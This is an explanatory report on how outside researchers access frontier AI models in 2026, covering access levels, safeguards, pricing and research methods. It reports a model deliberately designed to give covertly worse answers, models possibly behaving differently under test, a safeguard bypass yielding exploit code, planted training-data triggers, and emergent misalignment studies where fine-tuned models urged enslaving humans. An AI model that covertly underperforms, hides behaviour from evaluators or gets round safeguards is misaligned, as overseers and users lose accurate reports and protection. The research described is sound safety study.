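# Access to frontier AI models for researchers outside major labs and its effect on the research they can do

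## What does access to a frontier model consist of?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest ones and keep them on their own computers. Everybody else uses these closed models through an app or an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to the model. Outside researchers are people who study or use a frontier model without working for its developer, such as academics, independent researchers and community groups. What they can do depends on the permissions the developer gives them. "Access" can mean anything from typing questions into a chat window, as a political scientist might, to stopping the model mid-sentence and overwriting the numbers inside it, as an engineer at the company can. The access gap is the difference between what these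 two people can do with the model.

### From prompt to text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Short common words usually stay whole, and longer ones are split. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which may become "com", "put" and "ation". Each token is then turned into a list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers that multiply, add and mix them. GPT-NeoX-20B, a small model by today's standards, has 44 layers and uses 6,144 numbers for each token (Black, Biderman et al., 2022).

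A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers by which its layers multiply their inputs. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same for every prompt. GPT-NeoX-20B has 20 billion of them, and larger models have hundreds of billions. Activations are the intermediate values that the layers compute while turning a particular prompt into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and change the model, and can recompute any activation.

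At the end of the stack comes one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in GPT-NeoX-20B). A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At temperature 0.5 the first token's probability would rise to about 87 per cent, and it would approach 100 per cent as the temperature approached 0. A sampling algorithm picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the computation runs again for the next one.

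Developers use gradients to train a model. They run it on enormous amounts of text and use a loss function to measure how badly it predicts each next token. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and the training software adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) puts the cost of training a state-of-the-art model from scratch in 2022 at tens of millions of dollars or more. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen data, costs far less. To find out which weights an output depends on most, researchers can also compute gradients without changing the weights.

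### Five kinds of access

To find out what access to models safety researchers need, Bucknall and Trager sorted what people do with language models into five categories, then used those categories to count papers and conduct interviews.

Sampling is the least demanding form of access. The researcher sends prompts from a program and collects the outputs, which makes it practical to submit the same job application 1,000 times under different names and compare the replies. A fuller interface also returns the logits or probabilities and offers a choice of sampling algorithm. With probabilities, the researcher can see from one request how close the model came to a different answer, instead of repeating the request many times.

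Fine-tuning lets outside researchers change how the model behaves. In the simplest version, they supply example inputs and the desired outputs. They might train a model on a few hundred harmless conversations, then test whether it still refuses dangerous requests it used to refuse. For finer control, they can write their own loss function, for example to penalise a particular habit, or use reinforcement learning, which gives each output a numerical reward and trains the model to produce outputs with higher rewards on average.

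Inspecting a model means looking at its weights, activations or gradients without changing them. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something about the text from the model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher may not need to see the raw activations, since the developer's server could run the probe and return only its score.

Modifying means intervening while the model runs. In an ablation, the researcher sets one part of the network to zero, or to its average value, and checks which ability suffers. In path patching, the researcher records one component's activations on one prompt and inserts them while the model processes another prompt. If the answer changes, that component probably carries information that matters for the answer.

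The remaining category, "meta", includes information such as the number of weights, and extra material such as snapshots from different stages of training and families of models that differ only in size or in fine-tuning. Black and colleagues published a snapshot for every 1,000 steps of a 150,000-step training run, so anyone can look for the point at which an ability appears. A researcher might also use this kind of access to check whether a test question appears in the training data, because a model can score well on questions it has memorised.

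Commercial interfaces offered little beyond sampling in August 2023. According to Bucknall and Trager's inventory, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all provided basic sampling, but only OpenAI returned token probabilities, for at most the five most likely tokens. Only OpenAI offered fine-tuning as standard, on its base GPT-3 models. None of the three let customers inspect or modify the models' internals.

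### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Writing on AI audits usually describes access with three terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines them for AI. With black-box access, a person can design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities or some of the activations. White-box access is full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to external evaluators, but draws one boundary differently. These evaluators are outside bodies that a developer or government lets test a model, often before release.

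| What the researcher does | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and reads outputs | Black-box | Black-box |
| Reads token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Views some activations | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tunes on chosen data | White-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tunes with a custom loss function | White-box | White-box |
| Computes gradients, changes activations | White-box | White-box |
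| Examines training data and documentation | "Outside-the-box" | A separate scale |

The row on fine-tuning matters in practice because companies sell fine-tuning as a service. Charnock and colleagues mention GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Those customers retrained the model without seeing its weights, so "grey-box" describes their access better than "white-box".

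Casper and colleagues add two more terms. Under "de facto white-box" access, a researcher can run any procedure on the model, including gradients and ablations, but cannot copy the weights. Their comparison of techniques lists no other difference from full white-box access. "Outside-the-box" access means access to training data, code, documentation and internal test results. It is independent of the other kinds of access, so a person may have all of a model's weights and know almost nothing about its training data.

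The three terms don't distinguish between some very different kinds of access. A chat window and an API both count as black-box access, but only the API allows thousands of automated requests. Differences in safeguards probably matter more. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and fallbacks to weaker models that a developer applies to requests it considers risky. An external evaluator may get a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't had the training that produces refusals, and may be able to switch the filters off. Charnock and colleagues class that as black-box access too, although ordinary customers have nothing like it and can't even study the filter separately from the model.

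Researchers disagree somewhat about how much black-box access can reveal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, and produce results that reflect how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but think them too weak on their own, because nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs and rare failures may lie among the rest. The two papers conflict less than their emphasis suggests, since the minimum for an informative audit can still be too little for a particular purpose.

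### Studying a model and using one

Some researchers study the model itself, while others use it as an instrument to study something else, such as proteins or parish records. The two groups have different needs. Researchers who use a model as an instrument mostly want the strongest one available, at an affordable price and without refusals in the middle of the work, and they don't need its gradients. Those who study models can often manage with a weaker one, provided that its internals are open and nobody alters it during the experiment.

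Some projects need both black-box and white-box access. Bucknall and Trager describe experiments in which auxiliary models write prompts for the model under study or classify its outputs. Suppose a doctoral student wants to know why an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English. She has a frontier model write 5,000 patient questions in both languages and grade the replies. This requires only black-box access, but the frontier model must be capable of judging medical Swahili. To find out why the advice differs, she records and patches activations in the open-weight model, which requires white-box access. Problems with either model can spoil the study. For example, the frontier model's safeguards may block questions about overdoses, and if its developer updates it mid-project, the early grades will no longer be comparable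 with the later ones.

### How release practices changed

Today's arrangements are only a few years old. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places releases on a six-step scale from fully closed to fully open, and finds that developers leaned towards openness until 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2. The company feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published four sizes in turn, with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four academic partners studied the model under a legal agreement or through a secure sampling interface. OpenAI found little evidence of misuse.

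OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and in June 2020 began offering access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: income, the difficulty smaller organisations would have in running so large a model, and the ability to respond to misuse, which a developer loses once the weights are public. Safety and business reasons both favoured the API, so the decision is little evidence of which mattered more. An academic access programme, which had tens of thousands of applicants, started with what the company called a very limited number of researchers.

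Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) turned this practice into a general idea. Under structured access, the developer controls how users interact with the model. This is meant to prevent harmful use and to stop users from escaping the controls by modifying or reproducing the system. Shevlane argues that a model is both a tool and information, in the form of a file that people can copy and examine. Withholding part of the information does not separate good uses from bad ones. When Microsoft researchers published a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to generate text, users either could not run it or found a substitute online and had the complete system. An API, by contrast, lets people use the model without giving them the file. That suits people who use models better than people who study them, though Shevlane suggests that developers could let academics run interpretability tests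 remotely on a private model.

Other developers continued to publish weights. Black and colleagues released GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022 because they considered open access critical for research on safety and model internals. Goldstein and colleagues estimated that in September 2022 the largest private models were still two to three times the size of the largest downloadable one. The capability gap has since shrunk to months. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Developers also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported in July that Moonshot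 had stopped taking subscriptions for an earlier model, Kimi K3, because it lacked computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines.

Anyone with the hardware can sample, fine-tune, inspect and modify a model whose weights are downloadable, though Solaiman notes that ordinary consumer machines are unlikely to handle large models. Training data is harder to get. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source. Fully open models do come with their training data and training code. A public consortium in Switzerland has released one that it trained on public supercomputers.

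## Who can use the strongest models in late 2026, and on what terms?

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is available to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it. A historian and a virologist can both pay for Fable, but a weaker model will often answer the virologist's questions about her own field.

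### Five sources of the access gap

A developer's staff can do more with its models than outside researchers can. The company may share its best model with only a few partners, or release it late. It may add safeguards that only its own staff can switch off. Outsiders may also be unable to pay for as much use, and they may lack access to fine-tuning or other ways of drawing out what the model can do.

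Mythos is the clearest case of a model withheld from general release. Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in April, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Only partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of important software, could use it. The company said wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It had some reason for caution, since in one test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a known vulnerability in the Windows kernel. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A university laboratory that wanted to use Mythos for research still had no obvious way to get access,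 because the programme was for organisations with systems to protect.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is an example of deployment lag. Google announced the model on 28 October and gave it first to cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program (TrustList, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). Paying developers, businesses and subscribers got it on 10 November (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, 2026). A thirteen-day wait hardly matters for a year-long sociology study, but Google had announced Carbon only two weeks after its previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, and at that pace a two-week lag leaves outsiders one model behind. The full gap was longer than thirteen days, since Google's staff had Carbon before the announcement.

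Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so comparing their scores shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. That difference is well within the test's standard error, which Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* puts at 3.5 to 4.5 points. The September versions were further apart on a coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9. These scores are averages over many tasks, most of which the safeguards probably never affect, so they are a poor guide for a toxicologist, who may find that the safeguards restrict nearly all of her work.

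Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports the same prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. At these prices, a study that sends 100,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each and gets 500-token replies would cost $2,800, which many grants could cover. Agents use far more tokens because they reread their earlier work at every step. Running an agent three times on each of 500 tasks would cost $27,000 at list price if each run reads 2 million tokens and writes 50,000.

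Discounts can change that figure a lot. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists $0.40 per million tokens for input already processed and stored, and $10 for storing new input for half an hour. If nine-tenths of the agent's input came from storage, the bill would drop from $27,000 to about $7,000. A team without a good engineer may therefore pay nearly four times as much for the same experiment. Rate limits can also restrict use. For one week after Fable 5 returned to service in July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it. After that, they had to use credits.

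GPT-6.2 Astra also doesn't support fine-tuning, according to TrustList. Unlike GPT-4o's customers, outsiders can't train Astra to do its best on a specialised task or check whether its refusals survive further training.

Anthropic has blocked another kind of experiment, apparently as a side effect of trying to hinder distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Since September, new API accounts can't edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the transcript of Claude's thinking. A researcher might make such an edit to test whether the model's conclusion depended on an earlier message. Anthropic said the change would cover all users with later models.

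### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the first Mythos-class model that Anthropic offered to the public. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. Requests on some topics went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and users were notified each time.

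One safeguard was invisible to users. According to the model's system card, a 319-page document on its safety, Fable was designed to give worse answers to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure used to train large models. The passage, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog the next day, listed three methods: changing the user's prompt, adding "steering vectors" to push the model's activations in a chosen direction, and fine-tuning that alters only a small number of weights.

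Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect at least 30 per cent of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1). The share would be lower if they sent more than that, as AI developers probably do.

Protests began within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several of them. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models and had recently led work at the research institute AI2, was appalled that a company could take away a tool he relied on without telling him, and called Anthropic "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, head of the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone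 else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy made it more believable that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, went further and suggested that the policy would hurt people who apply AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease. That doesn't follow from the system card's wording, which targeted frontier language models. False positives could still have hurt those people, and they wouldn't have known.

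Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but the company argued that a technical limit would avoid speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms". It said it hid the limit because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible one takes longer to build, while an invisible one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

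Anthropic apologised on 10 June, a day after the release, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. Programs using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. This addressed Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's objection, because the restriction itself remained. Willison would have preferred the company to drop it altogether.

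Hiding the limit was worse for research than the limit itself, because a researcher who gets a refusal knows that an answer is missing, while one who gets a deliberately weakened answer records it as the best the model can do. Anyone who measured Fable's skill at AI research before the change may have got too low a score, with no way of noticing. This is a problem for safety researchers, because an AI system's ability to speed up AI research is one of the things they most want to measure.

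### The directive on foreign nationals

Fable became unavailable two days after the apology. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the order, which required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". Unusually, some people inside the company lost access along with everyone outside it.

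The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for all users, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 was available for about three of its first 22 days.

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit.

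Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others shared its view. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those other public models already posed. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Stamos said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order.

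These tests show that one bypass was mostly harmless, but not that the next one would be, and on that point the government had a better case. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to bypasses. In Anthropic's defence, nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and the company had deliberately set the safeguards to block many harmless requests too. Because of this margin, a bypass can get past the safeguards without reaching anything dangerous, which is how Anthropic interprets the Amazon case.

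Similar but milder restrictions applied to OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June the company said that, at the administration's request, it would limit the model to customers the administration had approved. There were about 20, whom OpenAI did not name. An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary process in which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, and that it expected to widen access within weeks. It also said that Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold.

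Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company who could have new models, without a law or a process. RUSI has a similar objection to the executive order, which uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government previews. A researcher who loses access under such a rule can't find out what the rule is or argue that it shouldn't apply to her.

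On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The public version, Fable, stayed offline. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

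Users outside the United States, even in allied countries, had now seen that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. RUSI expects this to strengthen demands for national AI models and to push other countries towards open-weight ones. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months, but nobody can switch them off remotely. More immediately, a research group in Paris or São Paulo has to decide whether to build a three-year project on a model that the US government can cut off with a letter.

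### How the safeguards loosened

Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable's return. This smaller AI system checks requests and outputs and blocks those that look dangerous. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) noted that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. For a researcher who used Fable only to write analysis software, the July model was therefore slightly worse than the June one.

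Biologists had much less access at first, because Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes harmless requests setting off the safeguards and sessions sometimes stopping in the middle of a task. On 7 August Anthropic announced a more precise classifier. It had rewritten its rules for what to block, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 per cent.

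Most of the improvement behind that number was in everyday health questions, clinical tasks and teaching. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable Opus 5, so a scientist designing a protein gained almost nothing from the update. Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. When the company repeated the figure in September, it described it as a reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

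Anthropic defends the block by arguing that the same knowledge serves both good and bad ends. Scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and research on snake venom led to the blood-pressure drug captopril. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable could give a would-be weapon maker abilities available nowhere else, so the company preferred to block too much. It said the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. That is a fair defence of launching in June with a blunt filter. It is a weaker reason to keep legitimate biologists out indefinitely, and Anthropic seems to accept this, because it promised them a separate way in.

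When it released its September models, Anthropic set up a Life Sciences Verification Program in partnership with the US government, through which vetted scientists can use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research. It also relaxed the cybersecurity rules on its public model, Fable 5.1, which could look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session. Requests for help with penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission, still went to a weaker model.

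### The terms in December 2026

The three companies now sell access to their strongest general models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as its frontier model for the hardest projects, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) names scientists among Carbon's intended users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that Astra's lower prices came with stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI says may constrain some vulnerability research and security testing.

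| Model | Who can use it | Dollars per million tokens (input / output) | Main limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | All users | 8 / 40 | Safeguards on cybersecurity and biology | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists | 8 / 40 | Application; 30-day data retention by default | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers; API customers | 8 / 40 | Stricter cyber safeguards; no fine-tuning | Rojas; EconoTimes; TrustList |
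| Gemini 4 Carbon | AI Ultra subscribers; paying developers; businesses | 4 / 20 | In Search: daily limits, minimum age and supported countries only | Keverenge |

Carbon's price doubled on 1 December, from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20. AI Ultra subscriptions start at $100 a month in the United States. Subscribers can use Carbon in Google Search only if they have a personal Google account, are at least 18 and live in a supported country. A researcher with only a university account would need to open a personal one.

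Mythos has the strictest identity checks. Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which also covers weaker Claude models with reduced safeguards, and biologists apply through the life sciences programme. In September, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. Its current page on Mythos 5.2 lists a vetting requirement but mentions no restriction by country, so it is unclear whether an application from a hospital in Nairobi, for example, would be accepted.

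Data retention can be an obstacle even for those approved for access. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and responses for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. A hospital whose patients agreed that no outside company would store their records could not send those records to the model. Anthropic is developing a system that keeps the data on the customer's infrastructure. Until it is ready, some cyber programme customers with existing zero-retention agreements can keep them.

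Both verification programmes are for people who use a model as a tool in security or biology. The people who protested in June study language models themselves, and neither programme is for that kind of research.

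## Which studies can be done with each kind of access?

The researchers who protested in June can still send prompts to a frontier model, and much research needs only that. In April 2023 Bucknall and Trager collected 66 AI safety papers and sorted them by how the researchers had accessed the models. Six relied on an API alone, and five of those were evaluations, which measure what a model can do or how it behaves. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, relied on an API alone. Most of them studied a model that the researchers had downloaded or that their own organisation had built.

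### Sampling

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a chatbot tells people that it is human. She writes prompts that resemble real conversations, uses a program to send each one many times, and has human readers or a second model sort the replies. The share of replies in which the chatbot claims to be human is her estimate for conversations of that kind.

A common behaviour shows up quickly, but a rare one takes a lot of replies. If the chatbot makes the claim in a fraction p of its replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95 per cent chance, she sets this equal to 0.95 and solves for n:

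n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies, a researcher needs to sample 29,956 replies. At the prices listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a 1,000-token conversation with a 500-token reply costs 2.8 cents.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Replies for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost on Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $8 |
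| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $840 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | $84,000 |

She can cut the bill from $840 to about $600 by storing the prompt, which is the same each time, and paying $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists batch processing, in which replies arrive later, at half price, and Anthropic offered the same discount on Mythos 5.1. New customers may find batch processing slow, though. OpenAI's lowest paid tier allows only 1.5 million tokens in the batch queue for Astra at once, so she would have to submit her 30 million tokens of prompts in about 20 instalments.

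Reasoning can make the cost much higher, because developers charge for it as output. If the model generates 2,000 reasoning tokens before each reply, $840 becomes about $3,200. All these figures are for a single prompt, so testing 200 different conversations this thoroughly would cost $168,000 even without the reasoning.

Sorting the replies is difficult even with a second model, because someone has to read every reply it flags. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, then 30,000 replies will produce about 30 false alarms and three real cases.

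If she finds no real cases, she can be 95 per cent confident that the rate for this prompt is below one in 10,000. A chatbot that has ten million such conversations a day could still claim to be human 1,000 times a day. She has also learned very little about other prompts. Some failures need a trigger, such as a phrase that somebody planted in the training data, so she won't find them by repeating an ordinary prompt, however many times she does it.

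Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an external evaluator, worried that this might have lowered the rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ordinary sampling shows only the final answer. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators the model's raw reasoning, which can help show whether a model scored poorly because it couldn't do the task or because it refused to try.

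### Token probabilities

Token probabilities can let researchers find rare behaviour with far fewer samples. For example, when a user asks "Are you a person?", the API might report a probability of 0.001 that the reply will begin with "Yes".

Many replies that begin with "Yes" may be harmless, for instance if the model goes on to say that it understands the question but is an AI. The researcher therefore supplies "Yes" as the first word and samples 300 continuations. If the model claims to be human in 30 of them, she multiplies 30/300 by 0.001, the probability that a reply begins with "Yes". She estimates that one reply in 10,000 begins with "Yes" and claims the model is human. The standard error is about 17 per cent of the estimate. She would need to sample about 330,000 whole replies to be equally precise.

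This works only if the interface lets her write the start of the reply and shows the probability of even unlikely tokens. If it shows only the five most likely tokens, "Yes" may not be among them. The estimate is also a minimum, because the model could begin its claim with other words, and she would have to measure each of those openings separately.

The strongest models no longer provide the token probabilities this method needs. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can't request them while a model is reasoning, and they can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. They can turn it off in weaker GPT-6 models, so the method still works on those.

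Reasoning would make the method less powerful even if OpenAI returned the probabilities. The chance that the answer begins with "Yes" depends on the reasoning the model has just written, which differs from run to run. A researcher would have to average over many runs, and if the reasoning rarely leads to the claim, this would be little better than counting replies.

### Fine-tuning

Researchers who can sample from a model can test it as its developer released it. If they can also fine-tune it, they can study how further training changes it. The best-known study of this kind found an unexpected side effect.

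Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary from the study's publisher, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as it had been trained to do. But it also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, the model sometimes proposed that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

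The experiment's two controls were a version of the model trained on secure code and a version trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither became misaligned. This suggests that flawed code isn't enough by itself to cause misalignment, and that it matters whether the example looks like a betrayal of the user. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which the educational version became significantly more misaligned than the original model.

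*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20 per cent figure comes from the eight questions that Betley's team chose after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is still strange for a model whose extra training consisted entirely of code.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and collected three completions of each. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after it was trained on secure code, but about threatening the person with a gun after it was trained on insecure code. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, and its scores agreed only moderately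 with those of a second scorer.

GPT-4o became misaligned again, with increases of 13.4 percentage points on this test and 23.1 on a test of deception. The open-weight models were less consistent. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each one twice with different random seeds, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, were significantly affected both times. Three others were affected once. A group that could afford to train only small models might therefore have concluded that there was no effect.

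Training data matters as well as size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments by Chua and colleagues on Qwen3-32B, in which insecure code produced no emergent misalignment but medical data produced a rate of about 42 per cent. This may explain much of an apparent conflict in the literature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but many of the studies since Betley's have used data other than code. The same paper reports that insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while incorrect advice makes them recommend harmful things.

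*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that narrow fine-tuning can produce misalignment, but concludes that the effect is much more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. However, the good and bad examples differed in length, and when the researchers evened out the lengths, the quick cure largely disappeared and the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The dispute is therefore mostly about how stable the change is and what it consists of.

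Betley's team needed only the fine-tuning that OpenAI sold to customers to make their discovery in GPT-4o. That access was not enough for all of Schreiber and Goldstein's follow-up study. They saved copies of the open-weight models during training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before it became misaligned, so in most cases stopping early would have avoided the problem with little loss of coding ability. They had no intermediate copies of GPT-4o. Instead they reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and this removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment. They also had to use an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size when testing whether larger models were more susceptible.

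New groups can no longer start this experiment on OpenAI's platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to begin since 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new training runs from 6 January 2027. Models already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. From 6 January 2027, outsiders who want to study what fine-tuning does to an OpenAI model will need a special arrangement or another seller.

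### Model internals

Fine-tuning shows that certain data changed a model's behaviour, but not what changed inside it. Researchers need the model's activations to find that out, and they usually begin with a probe.

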